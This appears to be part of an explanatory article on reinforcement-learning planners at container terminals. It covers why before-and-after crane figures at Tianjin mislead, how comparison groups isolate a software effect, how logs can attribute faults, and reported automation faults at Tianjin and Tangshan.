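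There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a reinforcement-learning planner running a working container terminal. One may exist, since suppliers have little reason to publish their methods, and the terms "AI" and "optimisation" could describe almost any method. A Chinese patent, *Container position recommendation method, system, equipment and medium based on reinforcement learning*, describes a program that estimates an action value for each available storage slot and recommends the slot with the highest value. The patent is evidence that someone has designed such a planner, but not that any terminal uses it.

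### What a before-and-after figure cannot show

The rise in crane utilisation at Tianjin is hard to interpret, as such figures are generally, because more traffic alone can raise utilisation, the share of available time that a crane spends working. 光明日报's *活力中国调研行* (2026) reports that the port's container traffic grew by 9.5 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, the quarter in which the yard system started. If the number of cranes, their hours and the time per move stayed the same, that growth would increase working time by 9.5 per cent.

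If the terminal's traffic grew at the same rate, and the 12.3 per cent is a relative increase over the same period, then only

1.123/1.095 − 1 ≈ 2.6 per cent

would remain for the yard system and everything else to explain. This is not an estimate of the system's effect, because the traffic figure covers the whole port. Any measurement that runs past April also includes the effect of the new vehicle dispatcher. Utilisation can even rise because of unnecessary relocations.

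Moves per hour is a better measure, but it also depends on demand. A crane that waits for trucks a third of the time will make more moves per hour if trucks arrive more often. Staff and working methods can change as well. At Houston, Kaleris and the port also adapted workflows and improved data quality, so some of the gain might have been possible without new software. If a terminal buys software after an unusually bad quarter, the next quarter will probably be better with or without the software.

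A comparison group removes much of this uncertainty. The table gives invented figures for moves per crane hour at a terminal that introduces software in only some of its blocks.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks with the software | 10.0 | 12.1 | +21% |
| Blocks without it | 10.0 | 11.0 | +10% |

The first row shows a 21 per cent improvement with the software, but the other blocks improved by 10 per cent without it, perhaps because traffic grew. If all blocks would otherwise have changed alike, the software's own effect is 12.1/11.0 − 1, or 10 per cent.

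Air Freight News reports that Houston's rollout began with road trucks in a small section of the yard. A terminal could use such a start to compare blocks that use the software with blocks that don't. The comparison fails if the software takes the best cranes or operators from the other blocks, because their results get worse and the software looks better than it is. A terminal can avoid this by switching the software on and off for the whole yard on randomly chosen days. It should exclude the first hours after each switch, because queues left by one planner affect the other's results.

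Suppliers also publish ranges of improvement for whole groups of products. Container News' *Kaleris launches AI powered yard intelligence suite for container terminals* repeats Kaleris's claim, based on "early performance indicators", that its new suite can reduce relocations by 20 to 35 per cent. A terminal cannot predict its own gain from such a range, because the number of avoidable relocations depends on how full its yard is and which stacking rule it uses now.

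### Whose fault was it?

When an automated terminal has a problem, the planner is only one possible cause. To find out which part failed, investigators need a log of the information the planner received, the commands it issued and what the machines then did.

| Source of the fault | What the log would show |
|---|---|
| Data | The planner's input did not match the real yard |
| Communication network | The order reached the machine late or not at all |
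| Crane or vehicle | The order arrived, but the machine could not carry it out properly |
| Planner | The input was correct and the machines obeyed, but another permitted order was clearly better on what was known at the time |

Investigators can then give a learned planner the same input again and check whether it makes the same choice. They can also change one number in the input at a time to find out what the choice depends on.

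Ports have reported several faults in automated equipment that provide no evidence about learned policies. At Tianjin, the automatic quay cranes at first lowered containers into place in a single movement, which a veteran crane operator considered too fast. 包 (2026), in *时代人物丨无人码头，一个老岸桥司机还能做什么*, reports that engineers then added the pause that human operators make, so that the crane stops for one second about 30 centimetres above the surface and then continues more slowly. The flaw was in a fixed control sequence, which a programmer could correct directly.

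At Tangshan, driverless trucks from different manufacturers got stuck facing one another at junctions until the port introduced virtual traffic lights. This resembles the deadlock described earlier, but 冀云 does not attribute it to a learned policy. The inaccurate trip times in Tianjin's first vehicle dispatcher were a planning fault, but the source does not say that the dispatcher used a learned policy.

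Ports do not say which planners use reinforcement learning, so outsiders cannot tell whether a reported delay or collision involved one that does. It is therefore unknown whether such a planner has ever failed in a working terminal. A lack of published failures would not be evidence of safety, because nobody outside the ports knows how many of these planners are in use or how many hours they have run.
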